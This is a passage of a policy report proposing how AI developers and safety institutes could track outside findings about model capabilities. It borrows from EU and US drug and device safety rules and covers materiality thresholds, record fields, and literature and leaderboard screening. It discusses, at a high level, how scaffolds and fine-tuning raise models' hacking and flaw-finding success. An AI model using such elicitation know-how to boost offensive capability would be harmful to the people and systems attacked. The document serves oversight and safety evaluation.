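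Once a signal looks credible, people have to judge whether the drug is the cause. EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) tells companies to weigh all the evidence for and against. For spontaneous reports, that includes how soon the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it ended when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned when the patient resumed it. A company may not reject a case merely because the person who reported it thought the drug was not the cause.

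The company can conclude that the evidence refutes the signal, that the drug causes the harm (an identified risk), or that there is reason to suspect the drug causes it but the evidence is not conclusive (a potential risk). If the evidence is too weak for any of these conclusions, the signal normally stays open until the company's next periodic report, or moves to a faster procedure if it is urgent.

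According to EMA's *GVP Module IX*, a presentation on signal management, companies and authorities both detect signals, but a committee of safety experts assesses them, and the European Commission or a national authority makes the final decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, of drugs with a safety signal under evaluation. The agency stresses that a listed drug does not necessarily have the suspected risk. After the evaluation, it may do nothing, change the drug's label, require a programme to manage the risk, demand more data, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn.

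Individual reports also feed into the periodic reports that companies in the EU must submit to reassess each drug's benefits and risks. The drug's authorisation sets the schedule. Many older drugs follow a default schedule of one report every six months for the first two years on the market, one a year for the next two, and one every three years after that. Each periodic report must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken the drug. EMA acknowledges that such estimates are often hard to obtain and check, but even a rough one helps an assessor judge whether 20 individual reports are many or few.

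### Device rules that make the manufacturer look

Medical devices can fail in ways that drugs cannot, such as when a battery dies, software miscalculates a dose, or a nurse misreads a badly designed screen. Articles 83 to 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, set out how manufacturers must watch for such problems after a device goes on sale.

Article 83 requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system for every device, in proportion to its risk, and to actively gather data throughout the device's life. They must use the data to update the device's instructions, design information and assessment of benefits and risks.

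Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan. The plan must describe how the manufacturer will proactively collect technical literature and information about incidents, complaints and similar devices made by others. It must also state which indicators and threshold values the manufacturer will use to reassess the device. Unless the manufacturer can justify leaving it out, the plan must also include clinical follow-up, in which the manufacturer actively collects data on patients who use the device.

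Article 85 requires makers of the lowest-risk devices to summarise the results in a report and update it when necessary. Article 86 requires makers of all other devices to produce a periodic safety report, at least once a year for the two highest risk classes and at least every two years for the class below them. Like drug companies, these manufacturers must include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people use the product.

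Article 87 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These include faults that might have led to death or serious injury, so a manufacturer may have to report a fault that hurt nobody.

Article 88 deals with problems that are minor individually. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if the rise could significantly alter the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable risks. It must measure the rise against a rate it stated beforehand. For example, if the maker of an infusion pump expects 2 false alarms a month per 1,000 pumps and has 10,000 pumps in use, it should see about 20 false alarms a month. It would see 35 or more by chance only about once in 700 months.

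The US rules, in Part 803 of the federal device regulations, focus on reporting events that somebody has already noticed. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have 10 working days to report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. FDA can order surveillance of particular higher-risk devices, but no US rule requires a European-style surveillance plan for every device. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note on the new AEMS database, explains that the reporting requirements stay the same apart from changes to some codes.

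| Manufacturer's duty | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | For every device | Only where FDA orders surveillance |
| Report a serious threat to public health | Within 2 days | Within 5 working days, if the manufacturer must act to prevent substantial harm |
| Report a death | Within 10 days | Within 30 days |
| Report another serious injury | Within 15 days; 10 if the injury was unanticipated | Within 30 days |
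| Report a dangerous malfunction that hurt nobody | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |
| Report a rise in minor incidents | Yes, if it could change the balance of benefits and risks | No separate report |
| Regular safety report | Every one or two years, except for the lowest-risk class | Mainly for the highest-risk devices |

### What AI developers could borrow

Important evidence about drugs, devices and AI models emerges after release, but their makers have a reason not to look for it. A drug company that finds a new side effect may lose sales, and an AI developer that learns of a capability finding may have to add safeguards or restrict access. Medical law makes the search compulsory. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug company must run a monitoring system, audit it regularly, and employ a qualified person in the EU who is responsible for it. Governments must be able to impose penalties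 severe enough to deter neglect of these duties.

An AI developer could adopt several of the smaller rules without waiting for a law. It could start a deadline when any employee or contractor learns of a credible finding, and treat a result as new when it is unsure whether its own tests covered it. It could also accept reports from people who can't explain why their method works, as drug companies accept reports from patients who don't know whether the drug made them ill.

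The EU device rules suit AI better than the drug rules do for deciding where to look, because a device manufacturer must choose in advance which sources to search and then search them. Drug regulators encourage or require companies to search the scientific literature, but in its guideline EMA does not expect them to screen websites and social media that they do not run. A developer that copied this rule would have had no duty to look for XBOW's blog post about GPT-5 or NVIDIA's about Claude Opus 5. It would have had to deal with either post only if an employee happened to read it.

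Device manufacturers also have to state what they expect before they can report a significant change. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to publish a score with the token budget and scaffold used to obtain it.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug regulators need many reports because the patient in any one report might have fallen ill without the drug. A capability can be much easier to prove. If a developer has reported that its model cannot complete a network attack exercise, one genuine success that others can repeat is enough to show that it can. If the developer has reported a success rate of at most 1%, and a tester then succeeds in three out of ten new attempts, the chance of doing that well would be about 1 in 9,000 if the reported rate were right. The attempts need to be new because some published successes are lucky runs.

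The nearest medical equivalent to rerunning a model test is giving a patient the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Doctors can rarely justify that after a serious reaction, but a tester who still has access to the same model and tools can repeat the test. A developer or safety institute therefore has little use for the proportional reporting ratio, because it can investigate the first credible report without waiting for others to accumulate.

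The requirement for an identifiable patient would also exclude nearly every capability finding. Palisade showed that GPT-4o could solve more hacking exercises, and Poetiq improved the performance of Gemini 3 Pro, without anyone being harmed. A channel that required a victim would instead collect reports of incidents, which would arrive too late.

Medical regulators already make exceptions for some problems that have not harmed a patient, and these are closer to what is needed for AI. Where regional rules require reports of medication errors that staff caught before they reached anyone, those reports do not need to include a patient. Device manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. The most relevant exception is in EMA's guideline, which has a separate category for important safety findings that do not qualify as individual case reports, such as a laboratory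 or animal study suggesting that a drug could cause cancer in people. Companies should report these findings as soon as possible. A benchmark result is much like a laboratory finding, and it leaves a similar doubt about what will happen in practice. A model that solves a hacking exercise may still fail against a defended network, just as a substance that causes tumours in rats may not cause them in people.

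Publication is a more serious difficulty. Publishing a report that a drug damages the liver warns doctors and patients and gives almost no help to anyone who wants to hurt people. A report describing a new way to abuse a painkiller is an exception, but drug regulators can generally treat openness as a benefit. Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company to inform the authorities before or at the same time as it announces a safety concern, but does not require it to keep the concern quiet while someone fixes the problem. The main worry about AEMS is that people will misread the data. Morgan Lewis warns companies to expect more questions from consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers now that anyone can search and chart the reports.

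A report of a new capability may explain how to reproduce it. If a post describes how to build a scaffold that makes a model much better at attacking networks, the developer and its customers can learn from it, but so can attackers. A regulator can have a drug taken off pharmacy shelves, but if a model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw the copies already in circulation. A developer or safety institute that published every report in real time, as FDA now does, could therefore spread the danger. Software companies face a similar problem with security flaws, and their practice of receiving reports privately before publication is a better guide for handling such findings. The most harmless findings, such as a higher score on a set of grid puzzles, don't need to be kept private.

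Medical regulators can also use sales figures to estimate roughly how many people use a product. The estimate is crude, and many reactions go unreported, but regulators can at least tell a drug with a thousand users from one with ten million. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can count customers, requests and tokens. However, it usually cannot tell how many customers tried a particular scaffold and gained nothing, so three reports of success could come from ten attempts or ten thousand. If the weights are public, the developer cannot even count the users.

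Regulators can calculate a reporting ratio without knowing how many patients took a drug, because it compares the drug's reports with other reports. This works only because drug databases hold huge numbers of reports about ordinary reactions. So few capability findings have been published so far that a developer that calculated such a ratio would mostly learn which benchmarks outsiders like to work on.

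## Deciding in advance which findings to record

Before searching for outside findings about a model's capabilities, a developer or safety institute can define which findings it will record. Epidemiologists do this in an outbreak by writing a case definition, a statement of which patients count as cases, before they start counting. Without a similar definition, a developer will collect every leaderboard record and forum claim about its model, then have to choose which ones matter when it already knows which are inconvenient.

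Existing definitions of dangerous capability are too vague for deciding which findings to record. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government office to receive reports of AI capabilities that could endanger public safety or security. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that current definitions were too vague. The proposal relied on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The order referred to "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", among other things. It is unclear from this wording whether a 16-point gain on hacking exercises qualifies.

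O'Brien and colleagues expect vague definitions to cause both over-reporting and under-reporting. A company that fears liability for staying silent may report everything and overwhelm the people who read the reports, while one that is unsure whether legal protections cover a report may withhold it. Rating scales alone do not solve this, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more.

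### Listing the claims, scores and thresholds

The developer's safety case is the best place to start, because it states what the developer is relying on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a typical inability argument as a claim that the system crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. Each threshold becomes one row of the case definition. The invented developer from earlier might write the following:

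| Dangerous capability | Test | Tested score | Threshold | Margin | Material from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 200 hacking exercises | 31% | 40% | 9 points | 67 solved |
| Finding software flaws | 1,000 known flaws | 46% | 50% | 4 points | 470 found |
| Helping with dangerous biology | 400 laboratory questions | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 140 correct |

The last column shows the result at which a finding has used up a quarter of the margin.

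*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives three possible forms for a threshold on finding security flaws: a test score, the number of flaws found from a given list, or performance at high-school level. The last is not a number, so two experts could disagree about whether a model has reached it. The developer should decide how to judge this before the search, for example by giving high-school students the same test as the model and using their score as the threshold.

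Some developers concede that their model is dangerous and rely on safeguards, rather than arguing that it is incapable of serious harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of each kind of claim. The inability claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", so a finding obtained by any method, including fine-tuning, could refute it. The safeguards claim is that the system could cause serious harm, but that restrictions will hold and nobody will steal its weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains that a developer in this second situation can no longer argue inability. The developer has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable system without safeguards.

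A higher score can still matter then, because safeguards that are adequate for one level of capability may be too weak for the next. The developer should therefore list the next threshold above its model's current score. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable capability tiers for each risk that the code itself specifies, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their justification for release. A developer that has done this carefully has already written much of its case definition.

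### How much of the margin a finding must use

A finding is material when it uses up a share of the margin that the developer stated in advance. The share is

u = (S_found − S_dev) / (T − S_dev)

where S_found is the finder's score, S_dev the developer's score and T the threshold. The university group's 47% on the hacking exercises gives u = 16/9, or 178%, so the finding uses up the whole margin and more.

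The size of a gain is a poor guide to whether it is material. Suppose an outsider raises the model's score on the biology questions from 80 correct answers to 136. That 14-point gain uses only 23% of a 60-point margin, just short of a quarter. If another outsider gets the model to find 510 of the software flaws instead of 460, the gain is only 5 points, but it crosses the threshold because the margin there is 4 points.

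The US nuclear industry has used a rule of this kind. Its trade body, NEI, drafted guidance on when a power station may change its equipment or procedures without first asking the regulator (NEI, 2000). An increase in the radiation dose that engineers calculate for an accident counts as minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the gap between the current figure and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays below a lower guideline for that type of accident. In one of NEI's examples, a rise from 50 to 70 rem (a unit of radiation dose) needs no review because it uses 8% of the gap to the limit of 300 rem. In another, a rise from 4 to 4.5 rem needs review because it uses half of the gap to the limit of 5 rem.

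A 10% share is too small for most benchmarks because scores vary by chance. For the hacking exercises, it means solving two more than the developer's 62. Rerunning the developer's own method on 200 new exercises of the same difficulty would produce at least two more solutions about 44% of the time. With a share of a quarter, or five more exercises, the chance falls to about 31%, and with a half it falls to about 18%. A larger share causes fewer false alarms but gives less warning. A quarter is a reasonable starting point if recording findings takes little effort and the developer checks a result before acting on it.

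The developer also has to measure every finding from the same starting point, so S_dev should stay at the score in the safety case until the developer revises the case. If the developer recalculated the margin from each new best score, ten findings that each used just under 10% of the remaining margin could together use up about 65% of the original margin without any of them counting as material. Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted worried about dangers that build up in small steps like this. The developer should also record each immaterial finding in one line, because somebody may later combine two techniques that each added only 2 points.

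For some measures, the developer must also choose a scale. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 2 hours and the threshold is 16 hours. A finding of 4 hours uses 14% of the margin when measured in hours, but 33% when measured in doublings, because the threshold is three doublings away. Doublings are probably the better choice, since time horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

This rule depends on well-chosen thresholds. A developer that sets them too high will have wide margins and little to record. But a wide margin can also reflect caution. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers need a large margin because better scaffolds may make a model dangerous after release. Since a wide margin can have either cause, somebody outside the company should review the thresholds before the search begins. The European Commission's code also requires a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation,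 later improvements in capability, and uncertainties such as the accuracy of similar past assessments. A log of earlier findings would help a developer estimate all three.

### The minimum record

A record needs enough detail for someone else to understand the result and try to repeat it. Seven fields are enough for most findings. The table shows them filled in for the invented software-flaw result and compares them with the reporting fields that O'Brien and colleagues propose and with VERSIO-AI. VERSIO-AI is a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models, which Gringras and Salahshoor published in *Frontier Lag*.

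| Field | Example | O'Brien and colleagues | VERSIO-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | University group's blog post, 3 March | Name and address of the developer or evaluator | No item |
| Exact model version | Full identifier from the developer's service; tests run 20–24 February | Model identifier | Items 1–4: version, access, dates, model tier |
| Elicitation set-up | New scaffold; reasoning on; no fine-tuning; up to 2 million tokens per flaw | No field | Items 7–11: reasoning, effort, tools, scaffold, prompts |
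| Task and scoring | Developer's list of 1,000 flaws; a flaw counts if the model's input crashes the program | Partly, under evaluations | No separate item |
| Result and attempts | 510 found, one attempt each | Results of the evaluations | Item 12: sampling settings and number of runs |
| Cost | $3,000 in total | Only the computing used in training | No item; item 8 covers the reasoning budget |
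| Earlier figure | 460 found, one attempt each, from the developer's report | Results of tests before release | Item 6: comparator |

The fields from O'Brien and colleagues suit a developer reporting on its own model. They include training compute, current safeguards and incident response plans, which an outsider will seldom know. O'Brien and colleagues exclude fine-tuning techniques because these are commercially sensitive and thieves might want them. But if an outsider's result depends on fine-tuning, nobody can check it without knowing what the outsider did. The developer can keep such details in a restricted file instead of leaving them out. It should also copy their field for marking how sensitive a report is, since some records will explain how to do something dangerous.

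VERSIO-AI covers the elicitation set-up much better, but only three of its items are essential under the rule in *Frontier Lag*: the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. A companion document lists the version and the test date instead, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Either rule would accept a record of Project Zero's GPT-4 Turbo result that left out the scaffold. The EU code has a more useful list for this field, which includes test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

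The number of attempts matters because a model can score higher simply by trying more often, as GPT-4 Turbo did with Meta's original prompt.

Many records will be incomplete at first. *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text it could read gave the date of their tests. Among the papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. A developer that rejected incomplete reports would therefore exclude most of the academic literature. It should open a record once it has a source, a model and a claimed result, then write "not stated" in the empty fields and ask the finder for the missing details. Drug companies do much the same when a report lacks one of its four required elements.

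### Findings that do not fit the table

Many outsiders use their own tasks, as XBOW did, so their scores cannot be compared with the developer's thresholds. The case definition therefore needs a second criterion that covers results contradicting a statement by the developer. XBOW's result for GPT-5 conflicted with OpenAI's comparison of the model with o3. That conflict is enough to justify opening a record, marking the score as not comparable, and asking XBOW to try its scaffold on OpenAI's own tests.

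General gains are harder to deal with. The grid-puzzle scores from Poetiq and Land don't relate to any listed danger, and a developer that recorded every such score would fill its log with them. But if it ignored them all, it might miss a method that also works for hacking. It can record the method rather than the score and consider how closely the method is tied to the task. Drawing pictures of grids is unlikely to help anyone attack a network, but NVIDIA's lasting memory and supervising process might help with any long task. The developer should try methods that might help with other tasks on its listed tests and apply the materiality rule to the resulting scores.

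A finding may also reveal a danger that nobody had listed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a list that includes persuasion and a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources, and they expect to update it. A case definition should therefore have an open row for other dangers. To exclude results that are merely impressive, a finding should qualify under that row only if somebody describes how the capability could lead to serious harm.

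A developer may also learn of a technique tried only on another company's model. Signatories to the EU code commit to considering information about similar models when they identify risks, but gains do not transfer reliably. *Tycho*'s method worked equally well on models from two companies, but the scaffold in *Beyond the Model* helped one Claude model much less than its predecessor. When deciding whether to run a test, the developer can assume the whole gain will transfer. If a technique added 6 points to a rival's score on similar hacking exercises, it would use up two thirds of the 9-point margin and be worth trying. At about $10 per run, the average in AISI's work with Irregular, one pass through 200 exercises would cost around $2,000. A safety institute that tests several companies' models can use one record of the technique for all of them.

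Some outsiders make a result cheaper without improving it. Poetiq's system, for instance, cost less than half as much per puzzle as Google's. If a threshold assumes an attacker with a fixed budget, a fall in cost has the same effect as a rise in score, because the attacker can buy more attempts or longer ones. AISI's finding that each doubling of the budget adds about b points to the success rate makes a rough conversion possible:

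gain at the same budget ≈ b · log₂(r)

where r is the factor by which the cost has fallen. With AISI's illustrative b of 5.4 points, a fourfold fall in cost is worth about 10.8 points, more than the whole margin on the hacking exercises. The conversion assumes that the technique works equally well at larger budgets and that extra computing still helps.

Once extra computing stops improving a model's score, a fall in cost won't improve it either, but it may still undermine the safety case. For example, a developer might have argued that few criminals would pay $5,000 per attack. That argument would fail if somebody showed how to carry out the same attack for $50, even though the model's success rate had not changed. The developer should therefore state its assumed budget next to each threshold, and record any finding that brings a dangerous result within that budget.

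## Searching papers, preprints, code and leaderboards

Once a developer or safety institute has a case definition, it can search for findings that meet it. It has to choose sources, write queries, remove duplicates, screen the results by machine, have people review those that pass, record what remains, and check a sample of what was rejected. European drug regulators have run a search of this kind since 2015, and a recent audit of AI papers suggests how much material a search for AI findings would return.

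### How Europe monitors the medical literature

Drug companies in the EU normally have to search medical publications for suspected reactions to their own products. When many companies sell the same generic drug, each may read the same article and report the same patient, so EMA does part of the reading for them. EMA's *Medical literature monitoring* lists the 309 groups of active substances and 100 groups of herbal substances that its service covers. The agency gives priority to substances that many companies sell, and its budget limits how many it can cover. Companies must still search all the literature on other substances, and any publications on the covered substances that EMA does not read.

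Under EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015), a contractor searches a large biomedical database every weekday and two more specialised ones every month. The query for each substance joins its official name and its known synonyms with "OR". It has no language restriction and is not limited to articles indexed under drug safety, because EMA wants the widest possible coverage.

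Staff review the title, keywords and abstract of every record within a day of each search. They archive the records they reject, along with the reason. They check the others for duplicates, obtain translations where necessary, and separate confirmed cases from possible ones. EMA publishes the screening results daily, so a company can see why the contractor rejected an article.

In April 2024, EMA added MEDLINE, an index of biomedical journals, to the databases it searches. Another database it already searched included the same articles, but they appear in MEDLINE sooner. A source can therefore be worth adding just because it lists articles earlier.

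According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the service created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years and sent more than 101,000 reports to the database, including updates to earlier cases. That is about 10,000 reports a year, well under 1% of the nearly 1.8 million reports of all kinds that EudraVigilance received in 2025. The total share from the literature is higher, because companies also submit cases from their own searches. For AI models, published results probably make up a much larger share of what a developer can learn, since outsiders have few established ways to report a finding privately.

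Users also need time to adjust to a shared service. Citeline's *EMA's Medical Literature Monitoring Service Creates New Complexities For Pharma*, a trade-press article from the launch year, reported that several companies were struggling to fit their procedures to the service.

AI developers and safety institutes could divide the work in a similar way. A new scaffold may improve models from several companies, so one institute could search for new techniques for all of them. Each developer would then search for the names of its own models.

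### What a search of AI papers returns

*Frontier Lag* shows how large the AI literature is and how little of it is likely to matter. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to the start of April 2026. Their query combined "large language model" and "LLM" with well-known names such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. After they removed duplicates and non-English papers, 112,303 records remained. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result.

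Gringras and Salahshoor then compared the best model in each paper with the best model available at the time of its tests. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points, or about half the distance between those two models. Only 17.2% of the papers tested the best model available. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

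The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. For papers without one, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed no delay, the median gap rose to 14.84 points, and when they assumed a year, it fell to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scorable model, the median gap was 3.52 points, but researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully. It is safe to conclude that the typical paper tested a model some way behind the best, but the gap could have been about 4 points or about 10.

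The index measures only which model the researchers chose. Weak test conditions can reduce the score further, and their effects multiply. If a test has nine settings (for example, whether the model has tools or can reason at length) and a poor choice on each cuts performance by a tenth, the model achieves only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what it could have. This is only an illustration, because the real effects are not independent.

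Most papers therefore understate what current models can do. A group that tests last year's model with a plain prompt will rarely beat the developer's own score, and if it doesn't, its paper contains no capability finding on that task. The useful papers are the few in which researchers have built a scaffold, fine-tuned a model or used a lot of inference compute. Results on an older model can still be useful, because people may still be using that model and the technique may work on its successor.

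The selection rules in *Frontier Lag* serve a different purpose, so a developer should not copy them. They exclude papers that develop a prompting technique without testing it on a practical task, but such a technique may be what the developer needs to know about. They also exclude anything that is neither peer-reviewed nor on one of three preprint servers, which would rule out XBOW's and NVIDIA's blog posts.

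### Choosing the sources

Journals are the slowest source. *Frontier Lag* cites estimates from earlier research that the median time from submission to publication is 155 days for work on coding, 189 for medicine and 231 for education. The other delays in the table are rough judgements, informed where possible by the cases described earlier.

| Source | Usual delay after the result | Typical faults |
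|---|---|---|
| Preprints | Days to months | No peer review; a revision may add new results to a paper that keeps its original date |
| Journals | Five to eight months from submission | Models are often outdated by publication; many papers are behind paywalls |
| Company blogs | Days to weeks | Written to sell a product; tests are often private |
| Code repositories | Days to weeks | Claims without logs; code changes after the result; many copies |
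| Model-sharing sites | Days to weeks | Scores reported by the uploader; models trained on the test questions; only covers models with public weights |
| Leaderboards | Days to weeks | Systems tuned to public tasks; lucky runs; wrong labels |
| Competitions | Often months, until the deadline | Rules may limit computing or exclude commercial models |
| Security advisories | Weeks to months, until a fix is ready | Seldom give the model version or the method |
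| Forums and social media | Hours to days | Exaggeration, missing details, deleted posts |

Code repositories are valuable because they may contain the scaffold itself, which a developer can run on its own tests without waiting for a paper. The developer should save a copy of the exact version, since the owner may change the code later.

People upload fine-tuned versions of open-weight models to model-sharing sites. The descriptions often include benchmark scores, but a model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without becoming more capable. Developers should therefore look for gains that also appear on tests published after the upload.

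Security advisories are public notices about software flaws, and they often credit the finder. If one credits an AI system, an AI developer can ask the finder which model the system used and how much a person helped. Several such credits within a few weeks would justify asking, even if none of the advisories gave details.

Developers and safety institutes should treat a forum post as a tip to check. Someone who writes that a model "just broke into my test server" may be joking, or may have left the password in the prompt. But findings can appear on forums very quickly, and asking the poster for the log takes little effort.

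A team with limited time should start with preprints, leaderboards and the blogs of companies known to build good scaffolds, since these sources would have revealed most of the known cases. Journals can come last because many of their most useful papers will already have appeared as preprints.

### How leaderboards verify entries

Leaderboards take less reading than papers because their results are already in a table. A developer can save a copy each day, compare it with the previous day's, and set an alert for any entry that uses its model and beats the developer's own score. The reliability of an alert depends on how the leaderboard checks its entries.

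The strictest leaderboard hosts run entries themselves on tasks they have never published, which makes it difficult for entrants to tune a system to the answers. ARC Prize scored Poetiq's system this way on ARC-AGI-2. The protection is weaker for commercial models, because the host has to send the hidden tasks to the servers of the company that runs the model.

Other hosts publish the tasks and let entrants run them on their own systems. The entrants submit their answers, sometimes with a log of what the model did, and the host marks the answers. Marking confirms the score but can't rule out that the answers were in the model's training data or that a person helped. A detailed log makes cheating harder and shows which model produced each step. The least reliable leaderboards copy scores from entrants' papers or announcements.

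Even honest, well-checked scores can mislead when many teams compete. Suppose twenty teams enter systems that each have a 50% chance of solving any of 120 puzzles. On average, the best system will score about 58%, purely by luck. The example somewhat overstates the problem, since real puzzles differ in difficulty and similar systems tend to fail on the same ones. Running the leading system again on new tasks corrects for this, because its earlier luck will not carry over.

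Verifying a score also does little to establish what deserves credit for it, as the mislabelled Gemini 3 Pro score in Land's paper showed. For each leaderboard result, a developer should note who ran the test, whether the tasks were hidden, and which models and scaffold the entry used.

### Writing queries and removing duplicates

A developer needs one set of queries for its models and another for techniques. Like EMA's queries, those for models should include every name that people use. If the invented developer's model were called Heron 2, the query might be:

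"Heron 2" OR "Heron-2" OR "heron-2-0301" OR "Heron Code"

The third name is the identifier that programmers type to call the model, which is useful for finding code and precise methods sections. The fourth is a product that runs on the model. A technique query leaves out model names and combines methods with the dangers in the case definition:

(scaffold OR harness OR agent OR "test-time compute" OR "fine-tuning") AND (exploit OR vulnerability OR "capture the flag" OR pathogen)

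Searching by technique matters because many titles do not name a model. A title search for "GPT" would have missed both Land's paper on ARC-AGI-2 and Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. "CTF" stands for "capture the flag", the usual name for hacking exercises.

*Frontier Lag* measured how much its keywords missed. Gringras and Salahshoor had the same language model screen a random sample of 9,379 records that the keywords had not caught on two related topics, and it admitted 336 (3.6%). They estimated from this that the keywords had found only about 60% of the relevant papers on those topics since 2023. Some of the missed papers used a general term such as "conversational assistant" and named the specific model only in the methods section.

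Developers and institutes could instead have a language model read every new record, without filtering by keyword. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025) designed a test of this idea in medicine in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, comparing a language model with a standard keyword filter for finding randomised trials. For AI papers, the extra reading looks manageable. The two topics contained about 133,000 records outside the original search, or about 3,400 a month. If 3.6% of them test a language model, reading them all would add about 120 papers a month to the 364 that the keywords found.

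A developer should also compare the number of records it received with the total listed in the database. The first search for *Frontier Lag* returned only 76,940 records because the database limited how many rows it sent. A second search without the limit found another 35,363, nearly a third of the final total.

The same result may appear in a blog post, a code repository, a preprint and later a journal. *Frontier Lag* treats two records as duplicates if they share a digital identifier, or if they have the same first author, year and main benchmark. This rule works for papers but fails for a company post without a named author. Matching records by finder, model, task and score makes more sense for capability findings.

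The developer should link duplicates instead of deleting them. The earliest version shows when the finding became public, and later versions may add missing details. If a revised preprint also reports a result with a new model, that result needs its own record.

### Screening by machine, then by person

The 18,574 papers that *Frontier Lag* admitted cover 51 months, or about 364 a month. Suppose 1% of them contain a finding that meets the case definition. Suppose also that a language model screens them with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the papers that matter, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it rejects 95% of those that don't. These three percentages are illustrative. For N papers, of which a share p matter:

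true alarms = N × p × sensitivity = 364 × 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 3

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) = 364 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 18

A person would spend seven hours a month reading 21 papers, at 20 minutes each. About one in seven of the papers would be useful. The screen would miss about four findings a year.

The number of admitted papers is growing. It averaged 731 a month in 2025, which would give about 7 true alarms and 36 false ones. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how rare findings are. If only 0.1% of the 364 papers mattered, there would be about 18 false alarms a month and one real finding every three months.

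These figures assume that another filter has already removed papers that test no model. If the screen ran directly on the roughly 2,200 records a month from the original search, with the same specificity, false alarms would rise to about 110. To save effort, *Frontier Lag* ran a quick relevance check first, then a slower reading at the model's highest reasoning setting. A developer could do the same and give the second-stage model the full text, where available, and the table of claims, scores and thresholds from the developer's case definition. An abstract alone may report a 47% success rate without saying that the model's developer got 31%.

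Most evidence on how well language models screen papers comes from medical reviews, and it varies a great deal:

- In a review of language models in medicine by Chen and colleagues (2026), which *Frontier Lag* cites, GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 91.1% and a specificity of 92.1%. With those figures, the example would produce 3 true alarms and 28 false ones.
- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 each found at least 90% of the eligible studies from titles and abstracts, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%.
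- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models. Average sensitivity was 83.6%, but average specificity was only 36.6%. In the example, that would mean about 228 false alarms a month. Prompts that included the review's selection criteria did better on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged papers that are relevant.

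Some of the spread comes from older or smaller models, so a current model may do better than the weakest results suggest. Results still differ between prompts, which is a good reason to test a prompt before relying on it.

The largest of these studies shows how common false alarms can be in realistic conditions. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested models on 119,695 search results from 23 medical reviews. The best combinations of model and prompt found between 76% and 100% of the relevant papers, but only 0.4% to 9.6% of the papers they flagged were relevant. On a smaller, balanced set of 800, the best figure was 92.7%. The share fell because relevant papers were much rarer in the full search results, as they would be in a search for capability findings.

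People miss papers too. On the balanced set, the best human screener found 77.5% of the relevant papers, while the best model found all of them. Some pairings of models with each other or with people also found them all. If a developer used two models with the illustrative accuracy above and kept any paper that either one flagged, sensitivity would rise to 99% and false alarms would roughly double to 35 a month. This assumes that the models' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because models from different companies often struggle with the same papers.

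A developer that has labelled enough papers could also train its own screener. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, fine-tuned a small model (1.2 billion parameters) for a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its score on a combined measure of accuracy was about 81% higher than before fine-tuning. However, the starting score was weak, and few developers will have thousands of labelled capability findings.

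Screening for capability findings may be harder than screening for medical trials. A screener can recognise a randomised trial from the paper alone, but has to compare a paper with the developer's tests to tell whether it contains a capability finding. *Frontier Lag* found only moderate agreement even on the simpler question of which papers to include, when three models from different companies screened 150 papers with identical instructions. Pairs of models scored between 0.41 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

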